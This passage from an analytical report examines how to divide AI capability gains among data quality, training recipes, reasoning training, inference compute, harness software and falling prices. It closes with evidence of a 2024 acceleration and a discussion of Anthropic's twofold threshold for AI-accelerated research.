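| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The figure of 15 is the joint yearly gain compounded over six years. Patel and Han summarise the first two rows by saying that data contributed 3.24 times as much gain as the recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a log scale, data contributed only 1.9 times as much.

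### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent. They fitted the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset, and it explains 88% of the variation. But independent gains in compute would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, and the joint gain is only about 15. Even the upper end of its interval compounds to 20.

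Both results can be true, because an additive formula can fit well even when the two gains overlap heavily. To see this, suppose that the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and convert the measured gains into points:

| Points above the 2019 combination | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 0 | 10.8 |
| 2025 recipe | 5.7 | 11.8 |

If the gains were independent, the last cell would be 16.5. The best additive formula for these four numbers misses each by only 1.2 points and explains 94% of the variation, mostly because it captures the large difference between old and new data. The missing 4.7 points are a small share of the variation but a factor of 3 in compute, the difference between 44 and 15. An 88% fit is therefore weak evidence of independence.

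The two results also come from different budgets. The additive fit uses scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a joint gain of 15 means the newest combination matches the 2019 baseline with about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Models trained with so little compute may score close to random guessing, which would shrink the differences between their scores. Effects that add up at the larger budget could then save less compute than the product of their separate gains suggests.

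As with the architectural components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, changing the data first saves a factor of 12 and leaves a factor of about 1.25 for the recipe, so data gets 92% of the joint gain on a log scale. Changing the recipe first leaves a factor of about 4 for data, or 52%. Data gets the larger share in either order, with an average of 72%.

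### What a small grid can miss

Under the Chinchilla rule, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters more for models this small, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers who train on trillions of tokens would have to repeat many times.

However, the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of the newer datasets' larger size, only their better quality. A 290-million-parameter model needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough. By the same rule, a model trained with 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText.

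The grid probably undervalues the recipes for a different reason. Many changes to models since 2019 made large training runs possible by preventing numerical instabilities or limiting memory use, but they help small runs little. Patel and Han put mixture-of-experts designs, sparse attention and FlashAttention in this group. Another weakness is that they tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty for the recipes is larger than their intervals.

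Their result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset with many patents, court opinions and scientific papers, scored much lower than models trained on OpenWebText on OLMES, which mostly tests ordinary English prose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used twelve other benchmarks and reports a score of 13.0 for the newest dataset, Ultra-FineWeb, and 13.8 for the older DCLM-Baseline. A different dataset could do best on tests of coding or difficult mathematics.

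Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, expert-written data and everything after pretraining. Most of their datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the data.

### Millidge's argument

The grid is close to an experiment proposed earlier by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which would train a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture, with the same compute, on data from each year. Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress, and that they should model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for the view that most software progress comes from data.

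Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 model family, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though its architecture and training setup are almost the same. He attributes the difference to text that developers wrote, generated or selected for the tasks they wanted the model to do. He also cites the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have about $1 billion in revenue, and he believes most of it comes from large AI developers. He acknowledges some real algorithmic advances, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence.

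Millidge describes Qwen3's dataset as bigger as well as better, which weakens the example. Training on more text takes more compute, so part of the improvement is due to scale. Spending on data shows that developers expect it to help, but not how much compute it saves.

Controlled comparisons support him better, including one at a much larger scale than the grid. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, which takes about 4,800 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. The average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM-Baseline and 60.1 with Nvidia's own selection of web text. This 7-point range exceeds the gain from the architectural change that the paper proposes. The comparison covers only one architectural change and three recent datasets, so it does not settle the historical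 split, but it suggests that data quality still matters when models are large.

The main evidence against Millidge comes from Gundlach and colleagues. Their reconstruction of progress up to 2023 leaves out data and still accounts for a 3,360-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold, which leaves only a factor of 6.5 for data and everything else they omitted. They estimate that data contributed a factor of 3 or less, because most of the older web datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments are within a factor of 3 of one another. This conflicts less with Patel and Han's 12-fold gain than it seems, since the best public datasets appeared after 2023.

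More importantly, the 22,000 and 3,360 figures both describe loss on general text. Data chosen to teach mathematics or question answering may barely reduce that loss while greatly raising benchmark scores. Millidge's claim is instead about benchmark scores and useful skills. He expects Llama 2 to be better than Qwen3 at predicting spam and old forum posts, which nobody tests. Architecture could therefore explain most of the fall in loss even if data explains most of the rise in benchmark scores.

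Ho accepts that data is important but doubts that it can fully explain the measured rate of progress, because some studies try to exclude models trained on the output of other models and still find very fast progress. He also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year with little growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than algorithms whose advantage grows with scale.

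### Compute spent on a teacher

Some data gains depend on compute that the usual accounts leave out. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher" model, which also took compute to train. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. That is about a 33-fold gain if only the student's compute is counted. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, and the gain disappears. If BERT's training compute is divided among ten students, each accounts for 13%, and the gain is about 8-fold.

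*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) follows the usual practice of comparing distillation methods by the computing time spent on the student, which ranges from 16 to 37 GPU-hours. It acknowledges that this excludes the teacher's reinforcement learning. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) instead measures the energy used at every stage, and trains the same students without a teacher for comparison.

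Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher itself. A company that downloads a free model and trains on its output saves that compute. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no stronger teacher to download, so if it trains one for the purpose, that compute should count toward its total.

The experiments of Niklaus and colleagues show how large the omitted amount can be. They used language models to rewrite web pages as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten. At the speed that Li and colleagues report for a model of similar size, training this student takes about 6 GPU-days. The cost of the rewriting depends on the generator, the model that does it:

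| Generator | Rewriting | Rewriting and training, relative to training alone |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 8 GPU-days | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Over 15 GPU-months | Over 70 |

Suppose that a student trained on the rewritten text matches a model that used five times as much compute to train on ordinary web text. The usual count attributes the whole factor of 5 to software. Including the compute used for rewriting reduces the gain to 2.2 with the less compute-intensive method. With the more compute-intensive method, rewriting and training the student together take at least 14 times as much compute as training the model it matches. Reusing the text spreads the rewriting compute across several models. If ten students shared the text from the less compute-intensive method, each would show a gain of 4.4.

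Larger generators did not usually produce better text. A student with 6.2 billion parameters scored 16.9 when trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 when trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter one. Much of the gain in these experiments seems to come from putting existing text into a more useful form, since the student was not just copying the abilities of a larger model. Some of the gain may also come from practice for the test. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by nearly 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag.

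The computing time needed to generate whole datasets varies just as much. REWIRE, a dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 GPU-hours to generate with a 70-billion-parameter model. At the speed of the largest runs by Li and colleagues, that is enough computing time to train Gopher. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2 in 14,700 GPU-hours and got better benchmark results. Neither GPU-hour figure includes training the generator.

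Even filtered web text can depend on a large model. The quality filter for FineWeb-Edu relies on ratings by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. An analyst who counts only the compute used in the final training run will record the benefit of those ratings as software progress.

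## Separating reasoning training, inference compute and deployment

A deployed AI system's score depends on its base model, its post-training, the computation it uses for each answer, and the software around it. One score per system isn't enough to separate these effects, so METR (2026) describes an AI agent by a curve s(x), the score it reaches when it uses an amount x of money, time or tokens on a task. Increasing x moves the agent along its curve, whereas better post-training or tools shift the curve itself.

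Three comparisons divide a system's gain over its base model:

1. Keep the model and its software fixed and vary the inference compute.
2. Keep the inference compute fixed and compare the model before and after post-training.
3. Keep the model and the inference compute fixed and change the tools, instructions or other software.

Output tokens are a fair measure of inference compute if the models are the same size, because each token then takes roughly the same number of operations. If the sizes differ, the analyst has to multiply each model's token count by its operations per token.

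Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt at such accounting in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Most of the post-training enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But these gains are measured in training compute, so they leave out the cost of using the model. Picking the best of 100 answers might be equivalent to the same increase in training compute as fine-tuning a skill, but it makes every use about 100 times as expensive.

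### The move to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought to work through a problem before it answers. Developers train it to do this largely by reinforcement learning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as the move to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. This ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Other benchmarks and model pairs, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave ratios between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training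 probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

This gain doesn't count the extra compute needed to generate longer answers. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute to generate. Extended thinking instead made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long. Reasoning training therefore raised the score with little training compute, but anybody who needed that score on millions of questions had to use a lot of inference compute.

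The fitted curve may also understate the gain. OpenAI's later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes the curve too steep and the estimate of the extra compute needed to match o1 too low. Ho and Berg also had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

A gain of 10 also does not apply to every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models were no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked. Performance hardly improved at writing fiction and working out where a photograph was taken.

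### Training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking switched off. Ho and Berg used this to separate the effect of training from that of extended thinking, and found that each contributed about half of the gain on a log scale. For example, a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from training multiplied by 3.2-fold from extended thinking. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the estimate for training includes some benefit from longer answers.

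Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this with the same data. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of output tokens, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then compared this line with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at the number of tokens it used. The vertical gap is the benefit of the training when answer length is held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

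| Benchmark | Gain from training at fixed length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and Ord follows Ho and Berg in assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had improved the base model in between, the gain from reasoning training would be smaller than in the table. A straight line can't continue past 100%, but Ord finds that the gain from training is still the smaller one with an S-shaped curve.

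The bigger problem is that the split depends on the order of the changes. Ord changes the training first and the answer length second. The reverse order would start by giving the base model 30 times as many tokens, but no score is available for that combination. If the base model could not use the extra tokens at all, longer answers would add nothing in this order, and training would get credit for all 34 points on MATH level 5. Averaging the two orders, as in the Shapley decomposition, would then halve the share from longer answers to 41% on MATH level 5, 31% on GPQA Diamond and 46% on OTIS Mock AIME. The true averages are probably a little higher, because even a base model can use some extra compute, for instance by answering many times and choosing the most common answer.

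Ord's order is the right one for estimating what a capability costs to use, since a customer has to pay for longer answers each time to get the last 28 points. But it poorly indicates how much the research on reasoning training contributed, because most of the extra tokens would have been useless without that training.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early reasoning model, and developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates the returns to RL and inference compute from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both graphs plot scores on the AIME competition itself against compute on a logarithmic axis. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about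 half as steep, so the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by R has the same effect as multiplying inference compute by √R.

Three other comparisons give roughly the same result. A later graph shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, although the tenfold increase in RL compute between those two models is Ord's assumption.

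Low returns from RL mattered little while it was a small part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, which is worthwhile if it cuts the compute needed for every answer by a factor of 3. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers could perhaps make one more tenfold increase in RL compute without greatly raising the total. Epoch AI also expected the rapid growth in reasoning training to end once it reached the scale of the largest training runs, after which it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

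Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of the gains from RL require longer answers, but doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the RL method. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, enough to remove the difference between RL and inference in Ord's estimate. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, so its early models are a weak basis for predicting later ones.

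Epoch AI points out that RL also lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's square-root rule can't describe these tasks, because no number of extra tokens would let the older model match the newer one's score.

### The same model in different software

The clearest published case of a gain from software alone comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the foundation that runs it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that show the model each game and carry out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses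 long histories (OpenAI calls this compaction).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
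| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both settings are at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raises the score by 35.9 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%.

In the table, moving from no effort with the standard harness to maximum effort with the Provider Adapter adds 63.4 points. If effort changes first, it accounts for 27.5 of those points and the harness for 35.9, but if the harness changes first, it accounts for 61.5 and effort for only 1.9. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 48.7 points, or 77% of the gain.

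The two orders differ so much mainly because a score of 96.7% leaves little room for improvement. Comparing odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) partly corrects for this. Maximum effort has a similar effect in both harnesses on this measure, multiplying the odds by 3.1 with the standard harness and by 2.4 with the Provider Adapter. But near 100%, small changes in score change the odds greatly. Replacing the 98.6% score at maximum effort with the 99.9% score at high effort would raise the Provider Adapter multiplier from 2.4 to 34.

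Effort settings are not a reliable measure of inference compute either. With the standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run at no effort, probably because a player who plans well needs fewer moves. No effort also scored 17.7 points higher than low effort. Analysts who want to hold inference compute fixed should therefore match runs by cost or tokens. The closest match in the table is between maximum effort with the standard harness, at $26,098, and no effort with the Provider Adapter, at $23,457. The Provider Adapter run scored 34 points higher. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same comparison.

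OpenAI had tested the same changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction, while using a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show a similar benefit.

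These gains depend on post-training. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, so a harness that discards this reasoning takes away information the models learned to use. Another developer's model, trained without that feature, might gain much less from keeping its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reports results from both harnesses because the standard one compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

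Comparisons over time should use the same harness. The figures that spread after the launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW admitted after making the same comparison in its coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Of the apparent 92-point improvement, about 55 points came from the newer model and 37 from the change of harness and effort setting. The 55 points still combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and any change in inference compute.

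### What a falling price measures

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose how many operations an answer takes, but they do publish prices. The price P of completing a task is the product of four factors:

$$P = T \times F \times H \times M$$

The price of a task is T × F × H × M, where T is the number of tokens, F the operations per token, H the seller's cost per operation, and M the ratio of price to cost. Prices can therefore fall because answers get shorter, models get smaller or better designed, hardware gets cheaper, or competition reduces margins. Only a fall in T × F means that the task takes less inference compute.

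Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its prices between April 2024 and November 2025, so the totals include the cost of longer answers. They then regressed the logarithm of this total on the score and the date. The main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9), which they summarise as 5 to 10 times. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes a price increase.

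Restricting the analysis to open-weight models removes most of the effect of margins. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. Comparing these rates with those for all models suggests that shrinking margins contributed a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on OTIS Mock AIME, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

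To remove the effect of hardware, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43, leaves 3.2 and 3.3, the source of their estimate that algorithmic progress made inference about 3 times as efficient each year. According to the title of the hardware study they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a factor of only 1.3 and would leave 3.5 and 3.6. The choice of models matters more. When they include every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, the adjusted figure is 0.85, which means no improvement.

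The factor of 3 describes inference compute, so it can't replace the efficiency factor in the calculation of effective compute. If better methods cut the training compute for some capability ninefold, a model that follows the Chinchilla rule would be a third of the size and take a third as much compute to run. A threefold yearly fall in inference compute would then correspond to a ninefold yearly fall in training compute. But developers can also reduce inference compute by training a small model for much longer, which takes more training compute. Some of the factor of 3 surely comes from this, and that part isn't a gain in training efficiency.

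Leaving out answer length can reverse the direction of a trend. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell threefold, which implies that the newer model's tokens were almost three times as expensive, so an index of token prices would have shown a large increase. The error goes the other way for the first reasoning models, which could have a lower price per token and still cost more per question.

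Epoch AI earlier estimated from token prices that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and level. It has since called this estimate poor evidence on the cost of reasoning models, because the estimate doesn't account for longer answers and may be unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a far slower fall in token prices. Its index tracks the average list price at constant capability, using a scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. It covers January 2025 to July 2026 and includes all benchmarked models on sale, not only the cheapest at each level. Prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4), or 0.51 in natural logarithms. Following the prices of individual models would have shown a fall of only 7% a year, because most of the improvement came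 from new models that were more capable but no cheaper.

The selection of models explains part of the gap between this figure and the others. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a similar index fell about 7-fold a year, or about 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to heavily used models. The fall was also uneven, with half of it occurring in two months of 2025 and none between January and July 2026.

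Zhu's results also depend on the distances between models on the capability scale. He refitted the scale without six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms when the capability estimates were taken at face value. Compute-equivalent gains calculated from a capability scale depend on the same distances, so a stable ranking is only weak evidence that those gains are correct.

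Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks fell or rose, and he withdrew the result he had given in an earlier version. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to assume the same use in earlier months. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman (2026) use in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report. As Zhu describes it, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that this price had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. His inconclusive result therefore doesn't contradict theirs.

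| Estimate | What has a price | Yearly fall | Longer answers | Hardware and margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | A token, at a fixed score | 9× to 900× | Left out | Included |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | 5× to 10× | Counted | Included |
| The same, adjusted | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | About 3× | Counted | Mostly removed |
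| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | About 13× | Counted | Included |
| Zhu, per token | A token, at average capability | 1.7× | Left out | Included |
| Zhu, per task | A completed task | Not established | Counted, from one measurement | Included |

The adjusted estimate of about 3 is the most relevant to how much less computation a task needs. The figure of 13 is closer to what a buyer experiences, provided the buyer switches to the cheapest suitable model each time.

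Prices fell for a fixed level of performance, but the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. They also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. Among the models in their main analysis, holding price constant reduces the yearly improvement in log-odds from 1.30 to 0.68 on GPQA Diamond, but only from 2.6 to 2.2 on OTIS Mock AIME. Higher spending per answer therefore seems to explain about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond and much less on OTIS Mock AIME.

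Redwood Research attributes the rise in inference costs to models completing longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage has not increased. Longer tasks may well explain the rise in costs on the software tasks used to measure time horizons, but they can't explain the rise on GPQA Diamond, where the questions have stayed the same and the best models have cost more to run on each one.

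## Attributing gains when developers do not disclose compute

Most of the methods described so far require knowing each model's training compute, but no reliable public estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026. Developers disclose even less about post-training, such as how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning and on which tasks.

Regressions on loss records cannot include models with undisclosed compute, because their size and amount of training text are also unknown. Researchers can still place these models on the common capability scale, but they need the training compute to convert capability into an efficiency gain. They can calculate catch-up rates only when the developer of the lower-compute model publishes enough to estimate its compute, as DeepSeek does. They can still retrain models with old and new methods, but only published ones. Price comparisons and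 tests of one model in different software still work, because they don't depend on knowing the training compute.

Outsiders can still measure the pace of progress and check whether it changed around the same time as a possible cause. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024, and there are several possible explanations.

### The breakpoint in 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the capabilities C of frontier models:

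$$C(t) = c + s_1 t + (s_2 - s_1)\max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

The slope is s₁ before the date τ and s₂ after it, and all three values are fitted together. The fitted breakpoint is in April 2024, when the slope nearly doubles from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

In simulated data with a twofold acceleration in 2027, the test detected the change about three months after it began. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases where the simulated progress was steady, because a program that is free to choose the date can often find one after which noisy points happen to rise more steeply. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise even odds to a probability of 72%.

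Later data make the acceleration more convincing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis of four measures from 2023 onward, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. These measures cover many of the same models, so they are not independent confirmations. The two estimated dates are also six months apart, so the data only loosely determine when the acceleration began.

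The best fit in Epoch AI's analysis used one line for reasoning models and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the current rate of growth is uncertain.

### Faster growth in compute

The capability formula from the Rosetta Stone paper, C = k ln F + b, allows a rough test of whether faster growth in compute caused the acceleration, even though nobody outside the companies knows the training compute, F. If k is 0.168 and nothing else changed, raising the slope by 0.337 units a year requires ln F to grow by an extra 0.337/0.168 = 2.0 a year. Training compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have had to grow about 30-fold a year from April 2024, or 900-fold in two years. The other estimates of k, 0.20 and 0.12, give 22-fold and 66-fold a year. Growth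 that fast would have been hard to miss in the companies' purchases of chips and electricity, so it is very unlikely to explain the acceleration.

Compute may still have produced much of the progress after 2024. The calculation holds k constant, but reasoning training could have increased what a model gains from each tenfold increase in compute. With compute still growing fourfold a year, k would have to rise from 0.168 to about 0.41 to explain the whole acceleration. In that case, the new training method would have caused the acceleration, but the faster progress would still stop if compute stopped growing.

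A comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests that factors other than compute drove the gains. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher on the Rosetta Stone scale, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year. By the formula, that improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.56/0.168), or 28 (16 to 106 with the other values of k). If GPT-5 did use less compute, the gain from everything except scale was even larger. This reasoning depends only on which model used more compute, which is much easier to establish than how much each used.

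This is a limited natural experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, and GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4.5 does not. The factor of 28 therefore combines the effects of algorithms, data, reasoning training and inference compute. Ho and Berg's central estimate for the move to reasoning models was about 10, which would leave a factor of about 3 for the rest. The comparison also lacks a model as large as GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's post-training. Such a model might have done better than either, so the result doesn't show that scale had stopped helping.

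### Reasoning training, data and AI assistance

Reasoning training fits the timing best, although developers made other changes in the same months, including, according to Epoch AI, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, attributes the faster growth in horizons to the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, for much the same reason as Ord. The capability index had not shown this slowdown by autumn 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

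The effect of better data is harder to assess because reinforcement learning needs its own data, namely problems with checkable answers, so developers had to expand the two together. Patel and Han's grid doesn't help here because it covers only public pretraining text and gives an average rate over six years.

Help from AI cannot explain a change in April 2024, because models could then complete only software tasks that take people a few minutes. It could plausibly explain why progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025.

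The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's study of Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the index by company. The 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about 2. Each company sped up once, which suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI did. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so this explanation requires a long gap between that model and Anthropic's large-scale use of reasoning training. Only Anthropic's unpublished records of training compute could confirm this explanation.

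### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

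Anthropic's statements came closer to the threshold during 2026. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In September, Anthropic judged that it had still not met the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi) gives the estimate in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as at least 1.5, which does not rule out 2. By early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

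Outside reviews matter because a company that judges itself against its own threshold has an interest in the answer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report's staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research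 group says*.

### Whether progress doubled

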